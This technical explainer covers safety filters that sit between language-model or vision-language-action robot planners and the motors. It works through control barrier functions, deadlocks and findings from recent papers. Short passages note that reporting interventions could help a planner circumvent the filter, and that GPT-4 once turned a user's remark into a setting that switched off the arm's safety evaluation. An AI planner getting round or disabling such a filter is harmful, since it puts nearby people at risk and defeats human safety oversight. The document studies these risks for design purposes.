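# Reporting Safety-Filter Interventions to Language-Model Robot Planners

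## The planner, the controller and the safety filter

Some robots now take their plans from a large language model, a program trained on text, and often on images too, that can turn an instruction such as "take this to reception" into a sequence of steps. The steps are not guaranteed to be safe, so engineers put a second program, the safety filter, between the plan and the motors. The filter passes safe commands and blocks, changes or replaces unsafe ones. Each time it blocks, changes or replaces a command is called an intervention. Control theorists have studied such filters for years, mostly without language models in mind. The question of what to tell the language model about an intervention is newer. It matters in practice because a model with no information about the filter may include the same blocked command in its next plan.

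### One robot, one corridor

Suppose someone tells a delivery robot to take a parcel to the far end of a corridor, and a person is standing halfway down it. Three layers of software handle the task: the planner, the controller and the safety filter.

The top layer is the language-model planner, a language or vision-language model that chooses the robot's next steps, skills or waypoints. It receives the instruction and a camera image and returns a short output. Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues (2026), in *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture*, built such a system for a humanoid and a four-legged robot. Their model can only choose to turn left or right by up to 45 degrees, in steps of 15, or go forward by up to 75 centimetres, in steps of 25. The survey by Du and Chan (2026), *Large Language Models in the Loop*, reports that a language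 model's decisions come seconds to minutes apart, while the control loop beneath it works in milliseconds. For one simulated robot arm, Naouali, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VLCP*, measured a median of 18.8 seconds each time a vision-language model rewrote the arm's control program. Between calls, the lower layers keep using the last output, and each new output is based on a camera image that is already out of date when the output arrives.

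The controller takes the waypoint and an estimate of the robot's position and outputs the nominal command, which is the command before the filter acts on it (here, "drive forward at 0.8 metres per second"). The wheeled robot in *BIG-CBF* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has no language model, but it has the usual split between a slower layer and a faster one. The slower layer picks a manoeuvre (pass on the left, sidestep, yield) twice a second, and the faster one produces a new command 20 times a second.

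The safety filter comes last. It receives the nominal command, the robot's state and the positions of nearby obstacles, and outputs the command that the motors follow. It has to keep up with the controller. On Li and colleagues' robot, 95% of the filter's calculations took under 3.9 milliseconds on a small onboard computer, although the laser-based obstacle detection refreshed only about ten times a second. A filter that checks 20 commands per second would check about 376 during an 18.8-second planning call, so it may intervene hundreds of times before the planner produces its next step.

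Some robots combine the planner and controller in a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot motions. The safety filter then sits immediately below the VLA.

### What "safe" means, and the quadratic program

The filter needs an exact definition of safety. Control engineers write the state of the robot and its surroundings as a list of numbers x (such as the robot's position and speed and the person's position) and choose a function h of that state. The safe set contains every state where h(x) ≥ 0. In the corridor, h could be the distance between the robot and the person minus a required clearance of half a metre.

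A robot can be clear of obstacles and still be in an unsafe state. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the example of a drone flying at an obstacle too fast for any command to prevent a crash. A safe set contains only states from which some sequence of commands keeps the robot inside the set indefinitely. For a simulated car on a race track, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed the largest such set and found that it shrinks away from the track's edge as the car's speed rises. The simple gap formula suits a robot that can change speed almost at once, but a heavy robot needs an h that includes its braking distance.

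A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h that is non-negative exactly on the safe states and for which, at every one of those states, some available command keeps h from falling too fast. With such a function in hand, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

> choose u to minimise ‖u − u_nom‖²
> subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

Here u_nom is the nominal command and u is the command the filter will send instead. The first line selects the u closest to u_nom, measured by squared distance. The second line uses a model of the robot's motion, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the part that doesn't depend on the command, and g(x)u is the part the command causes. L_f h(x) is the rate at which h changes because of f alone, and L_g h(x)u is the rate the command adds. Their sum is the total rate at which the safety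 margin h grows or shrinks. The function α is strictly increasing and equals zero at zero. It limits how fast the margin may shrink, allowing a faster decrease when h is large and none when h is zero. The problem is called a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear in u. Computers solve small quadratic programs very fast.

For example, suppose α(h) = h, so that a robot with h metres to spare may approach at no more than h metres per second. If the person is standing still, L_f h is zero and driving forward at speed u shrinks the margin at rate u, so the constraint becomes u ≤ h. Three metres from the person, h is 2.5 and the filter leaves the nominal speed of 0.8 metres per second unchanged. At 1.3 metres, the limit is 0.8. The filter reduces the speed to 0.5 metres per second at one metre and 0.1 at 60 centimetres, so the robot slows as it approaches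 the half-metre line and does not cross it. If the person starts walking towards the robot at half a metre per second, L_f h becomes −0.5 and the constraint tightens to u ≤ h − 0.5. At a gap of 80 centimetres, the robot then has to back away at 0.2 metres per second.

Kulkarni and colleagues use nearly the same rule in steps of a twentieth of a second. Each step must preserve at least 95% of the remaining clearance, so a robot with one metre of clearance may lose up to five centimetres in the next step, which is a rate of one metre per second.

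The choice of α also determines how cautiously the robot moves. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues use a language model to label the objects around a robot arm. For objects labelled as needing caution, such as a laptop when the arm is holding a cup of water, they make α less steep, so the arm approaches more slowly. The language model here supplies constraints to the filter rather than planning under it.

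### Filters that look ahead, and filters for rules

A predictive filter simulates what would happen next. In the basic version that Hsu and colleagues describe, it simulates the robot carrying out the nominal command for one step and then switching to a fallback such as braking. The filter passes the command if the fallback would still bring the robot to a known safe condition. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately, while it still works. More elaborate versions optimise a short trajectory whose first command stays as close as possible to the nominal one. Looking ahead takes computing time. In *Shield-Loco* (2026), a four-legged robot's filter plans five footsteps ahead but runs at only 3 Hz, while the walking policy beneath it runs at 50 Hz.

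A shield does the same job for discrete actions such as "enter the corridor" or "open the door". Software builds it automatically from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for specifying what must always hold, what must eventually happen and in what order. One rule for the delivery robot might be never to enter the corridor while a person is in it. Du and Chan cite a "safety chip" for language-model robots that compiles a user's constraints into temporal logic and vetoes any action that would violate them. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) presents a filter that intervenes earlier, when an action would leave the robot with no way to satisfy the rules later.

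### Three parts and three kinds of intervention

Hsu and colleagues show that these different filters all have the same three parts. A monitor checks whether a proposed command keeps the robot safe, a fallback policy keeps the robot safe from then on, and an intervention rule determines what to send to the motors when the monitor flags a command. Kulkarni and colleagues build the filter into their robots' controller. Their monitor is the 95% test, their fallback is zero velocity, and their intervention rule is to execute the best-scoring candidate motion that passes the test, or stop if none does. In a CBF filter, the inequality is the monitor and the quadratic program is the intervention rule. The fallback is less visible, but the definition of a CBF guarantees that an acceptable command exists.

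The intervention rule matters most to a planner because it determines what the robot does instead of the plan. The simplest rule, blocking, prevents the command from running. For a slow delivery robot, this usually means standing still, which is safe in front of a person who is also standing still. Blocking can be dangerous in other situations. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language-model agent driving a car at speed towards an obstacle, where refusing to steer causes the accident.

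Minimal modification, the CBF approach, changes an unsafe command to the nearest safe one. The robot still roughly follows the controller's command, but more slowly or a little to one side. Finding the nearest command requires a measure of distance, and Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that discrete actions may not have one. For example, no safe action is obviously closest to "enter the corridor", so a shield has to block that action or replace it with another.

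Replacement discards the proposed command and runs the fallback, which may be unrelated to that command, such as braking or reversing out of the corridor. This can be fast. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), replacing an unsafe action took about 43 milliseconds, within the 50 that a 20 Hz loop allows, while searching for a safe action near the original took more than four times that limit. Wang and colleagues explain that replacement causes jerky motion whenever the layer above keeps commanding motion towards the boundary, because control switches back and forth between the nominal command and the fallback.

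Krasowski and colleagues also describe masking, in which the software removes unsafe actions from the list of options before the planner chooses. No action then needs to be blocked, and the shortened list provides information about the constraint. The other methods act after the planner has chosen an action.

### A guarantee that leaves the planner out

The proof that a filter works doesn't depend on where the commands come from. In Kulkarni and colleagues' version, the robot starts in the safe set and at each step executes either a command that passed the test or a fallback that satisfies the same test, so the margin never becomes negative. The assumptions concern the motion model, the obstacle map, the existence of a fallback, the filter's own operation and the starting state. None concerns the planner, so the proof would hold even if the planner output random words.

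Their experiments with the humanoid support this. They ran it with versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and with NaVILA, a model built for navigation, as the high-level planner. With an obstacle in the way and no route planner, the robot collided in 80% of 20 trials without the barrier test and in none of 20 with it. With Claude as the high-level planner and the test on, the robot hit nothing but completed none of its five tasks. The four-legged robot still had some collisions with the test on, mostly with thin wires, table edges and narrow poles that its sensors had missed. Such sensing failures are the guarantee's main weakness. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a filter needs from the rest of the system, including fresh state estimates, met deadlines and feasible alternative commands, but the list does not include a well-behaved planner.

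This independence lets one team build the filter without knowing the task and another build the planner without knowing the filter. Either team can replace its part without redoing the proof. As a result, planners usually have no model of the filter.

The filter keeps the robot safe with any planner, but how well the robot performs its task still depends on the planner. Hsu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter, one that overrides only when it must, does not reduce the best achievable task performance. Reaching that performance, however, takes a planner optimised for the filtered robot, which will slow down near people whatever the command. A general-purpose language model proposes "forward 75 centimetres" as if the robot would move the full distance.

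Li and colleagues tested a remedy on their wheeled robot by giving the layer that chooses manoeuvres the same uncertainty margins as the filter. The filter's constraints were then active in 26.9% of control steps, down from 39.3% when that layer used a fixed margin. This layer is a hand-written scoring rule, so an engineer can copy the filter's geometry into it. With a language model, the natural substitute is to tell the model what the filter did.

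### What reaches the planner

Without a deliberate report, the planner has to infer the filter's intervention from its side effects. In the corridor example, where the filter has slowed the robot to a crawl in front of the person, the planner may observe any of four things.

The language model may not observe that its plan was changed. Kulkarni and colleagues' system moves any waypoint within 30 centimetres of an obstacle to a better spot nearby. The model's inputs are the user's command and the current scene, so its only sign of the change is a slightly different view.

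The safety filter can deadlock the robot by cancelling every command the controller gives. The robot stays safe but makes no further progress, and the planner may get only a timeout, which doesn't show whether a person is in the way or a door is locked. In Li and colleagues' simulations, a plain goal-seeking controller under a CBF filter never hit anything but failed to reach its goal in time in almost a third of 450 runs.

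When the safety filter intervenes, the planner may receive an error for a skill such as "go to the end of the corridor". This is a bare denial, a message indicating only that the action was not executed. A stuck wheel could produce the same message.

If a safety filter changes a command without reporting it, the planner may find the robot in an unexpected position. At each replan, the model in Naouali and colleagues' system receives its previous code, the commands that code produced, new camera images and the arm's current pose. The record of commands is accurate because they go straight to the simulated arm's joint controller. With a filter in between, the same record would list commands that never reached the motors, and the model would have to infer the intervention from the mismatch. Silent corrections also cause trouble for learned controllers by taking them into situations their training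 data did not cover.

Intervention feedback, a message describing what the filter blocked or changed and usually why, would remove this guesswork. The planner might then respond with cautious replanning, such as waiting for the person to leave, taking another route, or stopping to ask for help. But the message also describes what triggers the filter. It could make the planner more careful around the person, or it could help with circumvention, in which the new plan no longer triggers the filter but leaves the person in just as much danger.

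## How a filter can leave the robot stuck

A sound controller and a sound filter can together produce a deadlock even without a language model, as they did in Li and colleagues' simulations. An example small enough to work out by hand can show the mechanism.

### A disc between the robot and the goal

Take a robot that can move in any direction at any speed, so that its velocity equals the command: ẋ = u. The goal is at (3, 0), in metres, and a disc-shaped obstacle with a radius of one metre sits at the origin. The controller heads straight for the goal, faster the further away it is: u_nom = goal − x. For the safety margin, take h(x) = |x|² − 1, which is zero on the disc's edge and positive outside it, and keep α(h) = h. This margin changes at the rate 2x·u, so the filter's quadratic program accepts only commands with

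> 2x·u ≥ −(|x|² − 1)

and, of those, sends the one closest to u_nom.

The robot starts at (−2, 0), with the disc directly between it and the goal. The controller commands a forward speed u of 5 metres per second. The inequality is −4u ≥ −3, so the filter reduces the speed to 0.75. At (−1, 0), the robot is touching the disc. The controller commands a speed of 4, but the inequality is now −2u ≥ 0, so the filter reduces the speed to zero.

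| Robot's position | Nominal forward speed (m/s) | Speed after the filter (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | 6 | 1.33 |
| (−2, 0) | 5 | 0.75 |
| (−1.5, 0) | 4.5 | 0.42 |
| (−1.1, 0) | 4.1 | 0.10 |
| (−1, 0) | 4 | 0 |

The margin shrinks exponentially along this line. Five seconds after leaving (−2, 0), the robot is about a centimetre from the disc and has almost stopped. It is four metres from the goal, with open floor on both sides, but neither program uses it. The controller has no map, and the filter picks the safe command nearest to "straight ahead", which on this line is "straight ahead, but slower" and eventually "stop".

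A small sideways shift can end this deadlock. If the robot moves round the disc by an angle θ from the stuck point, the filter cancels the part of the command that points into the disc and leaves the part that runs along the edge, which moves the robot away from the stuck point at 3 sin θ metres per second. That speed is zero at the stuck point, but at one degree, a shift of less than two centimetres, it is five centimetres per second, and it grows as the robot moves. After about 1.7 seconds, the straight line to the goal no longer crosses the disc, and the filter stops intervening. On a real floor, a slipping wheel or a noisy position estimate would probably cause the initial shift.

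### A wall instead of a disc

In the next example, a long flat wall replaces the disc and crosses the robot's path one metre short of the origin. If x₁ is the forward coordinate and x₂ the sideways one, the margin is the distance to the wall, h = −1 − x₁. The constraint becomes u₁ ≤ h, which limits only the forward speed. The filter doesn't change the sideways command, −x₂, which steers the robot back towards the line through the goal.

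Five seconds after starting at (−3, 2), the robot is 1.3 centimetres from the wall and 1.3 centimetres to the side of the point that directly faces the goal, and it stays there. If it is shoved half a metre along the wall, the controller brings it back to within three centimetres of the same spot in at most three seconds.

A nudge frees the robot at the disc but not at the wall. This controller only ever moves the robot closer to the goal, and the filter only removes motion into the obstacle. On the disc, the robot sticks at the point of the edge farthest from the goal, so sliding either way brings it closer. On the wall, it sticks at the point nearest the goal, so sliding either way takes it farther away. To get round the wall, the robot has to move away from the goal for a while, which a controller that heads straight for the goal never does.

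### Where the stuck points lie

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out the general theory in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. They call a stuck point an undesired equilibrium, a state other than the goal at which the filtered robot is at rest. They assume that the goal lies inside the safe set and that, without the filter, the controller would bring the robot to it from any starting state.

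Under those assumptions, undesired equilibria lie only on the boundary of the safe set, where h = 0. This is because the filter holds the margin's rate of change at exactly −α(h) whenever it is correcting a command. The margin of a robot at rest is constant, so α(h) must be zero, and α is zero only at h = 0. The nominal motion must also point straight into the obstacle, with no component along the edge. (For robots with more complicated dynamics, "straight" depends on how the filter measures the distance between commands.) This is why the robot sticks at (−1, 0) and not at (1, 0) on the far side of the disc, where the nominal motion points outwards.

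Neither condition depends on which h or α the engineer picked, as long as the safe set stays the same. A steeper α makes the filter less conservative, but this only gets the robot to the same stuck point sooner.

In the plane, Mestres and colleagues could also count the stuck points. Except in borderline cases, a single obstacle of finite size produces an odd number of them, so there is at least one. Some are saddles, like the one on the disc, which the robot reaches only from an exact line of starting positions and leaves after almost any push. The others are stable, like the one on the wall, and any robot that starts near one ends up there. There is one more saddle than there are stable points. For example, a long wall with rounded ends has a stable point in the middle of the near face and a saddle at each end, where the robot could either round the end or slide back to the middle. In a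 closed room with the goal inside, there are as many saddles as stable points, so the total is even.

Whether the robot gets stuck depends on the controller as well as the shape of the obstacle. One of their examples is an empty round room, about six metres across if the units are metres. A controller that takes a curved path to the goal swings the robot out into the wall, where it stays, although the straight path was clear. For round obstacles and a robot that can move in every direction, they show that two controllers can have identical convergence rates, yet one leaves only a saddle point while the other creates a stable trap. Choosing a better controller does not always solve the problem. For one robot facing a U-shaped obstacle, they found a trap inside the U that persists under every linear controller capable of reaching the goal without the filter. A nonlinear controller might still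 get the robot out.

A filtered robot can also fail by entering a limit cycle, a closed loop that it repeats forever. In the plane, with a finite number of obstacles, a linear α with a steep enough slope rules out limit cycles, and every bounded path then ends at the goal or at a stuck point. This guarantee fails in three dimensions, where Mestres and colleagues give an example in which the state circles on the surface of a ball indefinitely, whatever the choice of h and α.

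The last possibility is that the robot runs away. This cannot happen if the obstacle is finite and α is linear and steep enough, but it can if the boundary of the safe set extends to infinity. For any linear system with fewer inputs than state variables, some safety rule forces the system to run away. Their formula gives a simple example, a cart whose only input is acceleration and whose speed must be at least its position minus one. At the origin the cart may stand still. Beyond the one-metre mark it can obey the rule only by driving away ever faster, so no controller can obey the rule and bring it back. The rule is artificial, but it shows that a robot can stay safe and still be unable to return to its goal.

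### Repeating the command, and noticing that it has failed

The filter in these examples has no memory. Its output depends on the robot's state and the nominal command, and neither changes at a stuck point. If the planner sends "go to the end of the corridor" again, the controller computes the same command from the same position, and the filter cuts it to zero again. At (−1, 0), a nominal speed of 40 gives the same result as a nominal speed of 4. A planner that can choose to go forward 25, 50 or 75 centimetres gets the same result from all three options here. Repeating the command works only if the world changes in the meantime, for example because the obstacle was a person who has walked off, and then waiting would have worked as well.

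Giving the controller a target that is not behind the wall does help, even though the constraint stays the same. Suppose the wall ends five metres to each side. From (−1, 0), the waypoint (−2, 6) gives the nominal command (−1, 6), which the filter leaves unchanged. From (−2, 6), the robot can drive past the end of the wall to (3, 6) and turn towards the goal. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly concludes that, for VLAs, avoiding collisions locally is not enough without something that guides the robot back to its task.

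The software has to detect the deadlock before anything can choose a new target, and counting interventions is a poor way to do that. The filter intervenes at every step on the way to the disc, and it keeps intervening while the robot slides successfully round the edge. A high count may only mean the robot is working in a tight space.

Speed alone is not a reliable sign either. A robot also stands still when it has arrived or has a jammed wheel, and a robot caught in a limit cycle keeps moving. Distance to the final goal gives false alarms on detours that the planner should make. On the way to (−2, 6), for example, the distance rises from 4 metres to 7.8. A more reliable sign of deadlock is that the robot has made no progress towards its current waypoint for some time and the filter was active for most of that time. If the robot makes no progress while the filter is idle, the cause is probably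 something else, such as a jammed wheel or a locked door.

The progress half of this test is common in recent systems. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025), which uses no language model, declares a deadlock when any of three triggers fires. One trigger is that a robot has not advanced to its next waypoint within a time budget and is not yet at its goal. *LG-VLN* (2026), a system for robots that follow spoken or written directions, reacts only when a loss of progress persists over a window of time, so a single failed action does not interrupt normal driving. *WayFinder* (2026) reports that its stall detector sometimes fires while the robot is still navigating normally. A longer window would reduce these false alarms but leave the robot in each real stall for longer.

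### Asking a language model for the way out

Choosing a waypoint round a wall requires some understanding of the layout, and several groups have used a language model to do it. *Foundation Models to the Rescue* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to teams of robots that must avoid collisions and stay within radio range of one another. The range requirement makes deadlock worse, because one robot stuck behind an obstacle holds back the whole team. A learned controller based on barrier functions enforces both requirements at all times. The system calls the language model only when the team's average speed falls below a threshold while the robots are, on average, still some distance from their goals.

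The prompt describes the task, the positions of the robots and their goals, and every obstacle the team has seen so far, as a list of coordinates or a picture from above. The model returns the number of the robot that will lead and a short list of waypoints for it. The other robots line up behind the leader for 100 control steps (30 seconds), and then all of them go back to seeking their own goals. If the team gets stuck again, the system calls the model again. In teams of ten or more, a simple rule picks the leader and several sub-leaders, and the model supplies only the waypoints.

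Garg and colleagues tested this in simulation on 20 rooms with five robots, 20 mazes with 25 robots and 100 obstacles, and 11 mazes with 50 robots and 375 obstacles. They chose layouts in which the controller always deadlocks without help. They compared language models, all versions of GPT and Claude from 2024 and earlier, with two other planners. One picked the leader and the waypoints at random, and fewer than half of the robots reached their goals. The other used A*, a standard algorithm that searches a grid for the shortest path. Several of the language models brought more robots to their goals than A* did in the rooms, and most of them did so in the large mazes. Text descriptions worked better than pictures and needed fewer calls, but they grew with every obstacle the robots discovered, and in the largest mazes they became too long for two of the models. In a trial, four real wheeled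 robots completed the task when GPT-3.5 chose the waypoints and deadlocked without it.

The random baseline shows that random waypoints free some robots, much as a random nudge frees the robot at the disc, but that most of the benefit comes from choosing waypoints that suit the layout. The paper also argues that the full system cannot deadlock, because some robot always has room to move. It defines deadlock as standing still, so this argument does not rule out wandering without arriving. In the rooms, the randomly led teams travelled further on average than any others and still mostly failed to arrive.

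The result is encouraging but narrow evidence about replanning under a constraint. The controller enforced its safety and connectivity requirements throughout, and the model could change only where the robots tried to go. The prompt included the map and the fact that the team was stuck, but not which commands the controller had refused or why. The hazards were also fixed obstacles at known positions, so a route that kept clear of them dealt with the danger completely. These experiments therefore could not distinguish cautious replanning from circumvention.

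Later systems, mostly for single robots, also detect a stall and then ask a model what to do, whether or not a filter caused the stall. *WayFinder* measured how often the model's new waypoints rescued a stalled robot in four simulated environments when the model had the full map. The recovery rate was between 26% and 60% with the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, and between 48% and 78% with a version about seven times as large. New waypoints can also make things worse. In one environment, waypoints from the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions led the robot away from a workable path, or into new trouble, at a rate of about 9%. A false alarm is therefore risky, because the model may redirect a robot that was doing fine.

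Other designs address the tendency to repeat a failed plan. *Stop Wandering* (2026) keeps a record of where the robot was, what it did and why the planner chose that action. When exploration stalls, a language model reads the record and gives guidance that changes how the planner ranks its next destinations. *LG-VLN* revises more of the plan with each failed attempt. It starts with its identification of the target, later switches temporarily to plain exploration, and finally marks the task as unrecoverable. *Talk2Escape* (2026) stops the robot when it is going in circles or has strayed badly, and turns the camera view into a short question for a person or a program that has the answer. Giving up and asking for help both count as cautious replanning, and neither requires the model to find a way through.

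### An arm that stops near a person

Unlike a wall, a person's hand moves, and it is what the filter protects. In the master's thesis *GPTAlly*, Bastin (2024) studied this case with a robot arm and a person stacking cubes at the same table. Software computes a danger score between 0 and 1 from the arm's speed, its distance from the nearest part of the person's body and whether it is moving towards them. Above 0.8, the arm stops. To keep it from staying stopped indefinitely, GPT-4 then picks one of three actions: wait, withdraw to an intermediate position and try again, or go for a different cube.

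The last two can work without any change to the safety rule because the score depends on direction. An arm that is too close to continue forwards may still be allowed to move away. GPT-4 receives the positions of the cubes, the gripper and the person, the current target, whether the arm is picking up or putting down, and how long it has been still. The user can add preferences in plain language. A separate check compares GPT-4's output with fixed limits. If GPT-4 names a cube that does not exist, the arm waits. If it proposes withdrawing too directly towards the person, the arm goes to a preset parking position instead.

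Bastin tested the choice in 24 situations, which combined two tasks, three distances to the target and four layouts of cubes. When the user gave no preferences, GPT-4's choices were sensible. It waited whenever the gripper was within 20 centimetres of its target. Further away, it switched to another cube if it was picking one up and another was available, and otherwise it withdrew.

The results were less reliable with explicit instructions. Bastin scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers across the possible actions so that a common action does not dominate. The mean was 0.79 when he rephrased one simple instruction in different ways, 0.85 across different simple instructions, and 0.70 when the instructions combined several conditions. Some individual instructions scored below 0.5. When he gave GPT-4 contradictory instructions, it kept to its usual pattern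 except in two situations, and in one of those it chose to switch cubes when no other cube was left. Bastin left open whether language models can make such decisions, except for uses that can tolerate mistakes. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably follow the instructions better, but its answers would still need checking whatever its score.

None of these mistakes could make the arm hit the person, because the danger score still governed every motion. A bad choice delayed the task instead. *GPTAlly* and the experiments of Garg and colleagues both show that the language model's errors cause delays as long as the constraint holds.

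But the constraint in *GPTAlly* does not always hold. The thesis also uses GPT-4 to turn the user's remarks about robots into a factor between 0 and 2 that scales the danger score. A nervous user gets a higher factor, so the arm stops earlier. For "I feel very confident, give me everything you have", GPT-4 returned 0, the value the thesis reserves for switching off the safety evaluation. In the easiest stacking task, lowering the factor from its normal setting of 1 to 0.5 cut the time from 60 seconds to 50, but the arm came within 24 centimetres of the person instead of staying at least 40 centimetres away.

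In the hardest task, the arm had to place cubes directly in the person's hand. It succeeded only at the 0.5 setting. At 1 and 1.5, the arm stopped short every time, even when the person moved their hand closer, and Bastin ended each trial after the arm had been stuck for more than 20 seconds. None of the actions on GPT-4's menu would have completed this task at the normal setting. Waiting, withdrawing or choosing another cube would not help, because the arm would still have to reach a hand inside the stopping distance. No waypoint solves this kind of deadlock, so the options are to abandon the task or loosen the constraint. Bastin regards the failure at the stricter settings as desirable, since the robot should not reach for the hand of a user who is afraid of it. Letting the user's words loosen the filter is easier to defend because the user is also the person at risk. But GPT-4 translates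 those words into a filter setting, so it can shorten the stopping distance by misreading a sentence.

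## What unreported corrections do to a learned policy

In a deadlock, the filter cancels the robot's motion, but in many other interventions the robot keeps moving and ends up somewhere the controller did not send it. The hand-written controller in the disc example can cope because it computes a sensible command from any position. A VLA may not, because it usually learns its motions by imitating demonstrations in which a person steers the robot through the task, and its output is reliable only in situations that resemble those demonstrations.

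### How one correction leads to more errors

Suppose a VLA has learned to put a cup on a shelf from 50 demonstrations in which the gripper always travels about 20 centimetres above the table. Someone then leaves a tall bottle in the way, and the filter raises the gripper to 40 centimetres. The wrist camera now shows the table from a height that appears in none of the demonstrations. The VLA still produces a command, but it hasn't been trained to choose a good one from that view. If the command is poor, the gripper moves to an even less familiar position, and the errors build up. The filter doesn't correct them as long as the gripper stays clear of the bottle.

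Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, give this problem an exact form. Let s stand for everything the VLA receives at one moment (the instruction, the camera images and the robot's joint angles). The distribution p₀(s) describes how often each such state occurs in the demonstrations, and p_S(s) how often it occurs when the VLA runs with the filter on. Distribution shift is the difference between the two, and Huang and colleagues measure it by

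> TV(p₀, p_S) = ∫ |p₀(s) − p_S(s)| ds

This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no states in common, though many textbooks halve it. The filter changes which actions the robot takes in a given state, and those actions change which states come next. Even a VLA that imitates its demonstrations perfectly can err in the new states, because the demonstrations contain no examples of what to do there.

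Many VLAs add to the problem by producing a chunk of small moves at once and running several of them before processing a new image. If a chunk contains ten forward moves of one centimetre and then "close the gripper", and the filter cancels four of the moves, the gripper closes four centimetres short of the cup. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes robots that start computing the next chunk while the current one is still running. If the filter corrects a move after the images for the next chunk were taken, that chunk can start from the wrong place too.

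### AEGIS and SafeLIBERO

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, measured how a CBF filter affects a VLA's performance. Their filter, AEGIS, works with an existing VLA without retraining. A vision-language model takes the instruction and a camera image and identifies the one object most likely to be in the way. Other software locates that object, collects points on its surface with depth cameras and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses them. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper. The safety margin h is the gap between the two ellipsoids, and a quadratic program corrects the VLA's command 20 times a second.

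The SafeLIBERO benchmark adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 simulated tabletop tasks, either near the target or in the robot's path. Each of the 32 resulting scenarios runs 50 times, for 1,600 episodes, and a collision does not end an episode. The VLA was π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. When it controlled both the position and the orientation of the gripper, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9% and the share of completed tasks from 57.8% to 67.5%.

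Corrections do not always make the robot fail its task. Without a filter, the arm may knock over a carton that then hides the object it was meant to pick up, and AEGIS prevented many such accidents. But Hu and colleagues also saw the arm avoid an obstacle and then fail, because the filter had moved it to heights that were rare in the training data, where the VLA behaved erratically. The overall success rate reflects both the failures the filter prevents and those it causes. In the suite of long tasks, the filter lowered the completion rate from 54.3% to 46.3%, but raised it when the VLA controlled only the gripper's position.

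The remaining collisions had other causes. The filter's proof assumes that the ellipsoids enclose the real objects. AEGIS sometimes picked the wrong obstacle, put it in the wrong place, or discarded so many surface points as noise that the ellipsoid was too small. AEGIS also constrains only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit something.

### Training on more than one path

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of corrections, and a remedy, on a real Franka arm. The remedy, InteR-VLA, leaves the filter as it is and changes the demonstrations. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or push a drawer shut, and in every trial an obstacle blocked the direct path. The two VLAs were π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each on 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more, which differed between conditions:

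- Ordinary demonstrations follow the direct path, with obstacles on the table but out of the way.
- Varied-path demonstrations have no blocking obstacle, but the operator takes a curved path or one shifted to the left or right.
- Avoidance demonstrations have a blocking obstacle, and the operator passes above it, to its left or to its right.

The filter followed the AEGIS design. The table gives safe success, the share of 20 trials in which the arm completed the task without a collision.

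| Task and VLA | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, with filter | Varied paths, with filter | Avoidance, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Both VLAs hit the obstacle in every trial without the filter and in none with it. But with the filter, π0.5 trained on ordinary demonstrations completed each task only once in 20 trials. Huang and colleagues also scored partial progress from 0 to 1, using milestones such as reaching the sponge and grasping it. Adding the filter cut this π0.5 model's score from 0.38 to 0.13 on the sponge task and from 0.73 to 0.33 on the drawer task. GR00T's score fell from 0.85 to 0.70 on the drawer task but rose from 0.46 to 0.55 on the sponge task, so the effect on progress depends on the model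 as well as the filter.

Twenty trials are enough to establish the main result for π0.5, since a rise from one success to 13 would almost never happen by chance. They are too few to show whether varied paths or avoidance works better on the sponge task, where π0.5 had 13 and 15 successes, respectively. GR00T's improvement with varied paths, from 8 successes to 14 or 15, is also less certain, though it occurred on both tasks.

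The gain did not come from having more data, because every condition used 200 demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues cut the additional demonstrations to 50, π0.5 still reached at least 0.50 on the sponge task with either kind of varied data. Avoidance demonstrations from one task also helped with another. After training on 100 avoidance demonstrations from the sponge task and 100 ordinary ones from the drawer task, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of trials. Both kinds of varied data also beat ordinary data by at least 0.20 in every setting with obstacles of a new size, type or location.

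A short proof shows that if the added demonstrations are closer to p_S than the ordinary ones are, mixing in any share of them brings the whole training set closer to p_S. For example, suppose the states fall into three groups: on the direct path, beside it and far from it. Ordinary demonstrations spend 90% of their time in the first group, 10% in the second and none in the third, while the filtered robot, whose distribution is p_S, spends 40%, 50% and 10%. The distance between the two is the sum of the absolute differences, 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1. Varied demonstrations that spend 50%, 50% and 0% are at a distance of 0.2 from p_S. A training set with one ordinary demonstration for every three varied ones spends 60%, 40% and 0%, so its distance is 0.4.

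The trials are better evidence than the proof. The proof treats p_S as fixed, but a retrained VLA proposes different motions, and the filter then corrects it in different places. A closer training set also does not guarantee that the VLA picks the right action.

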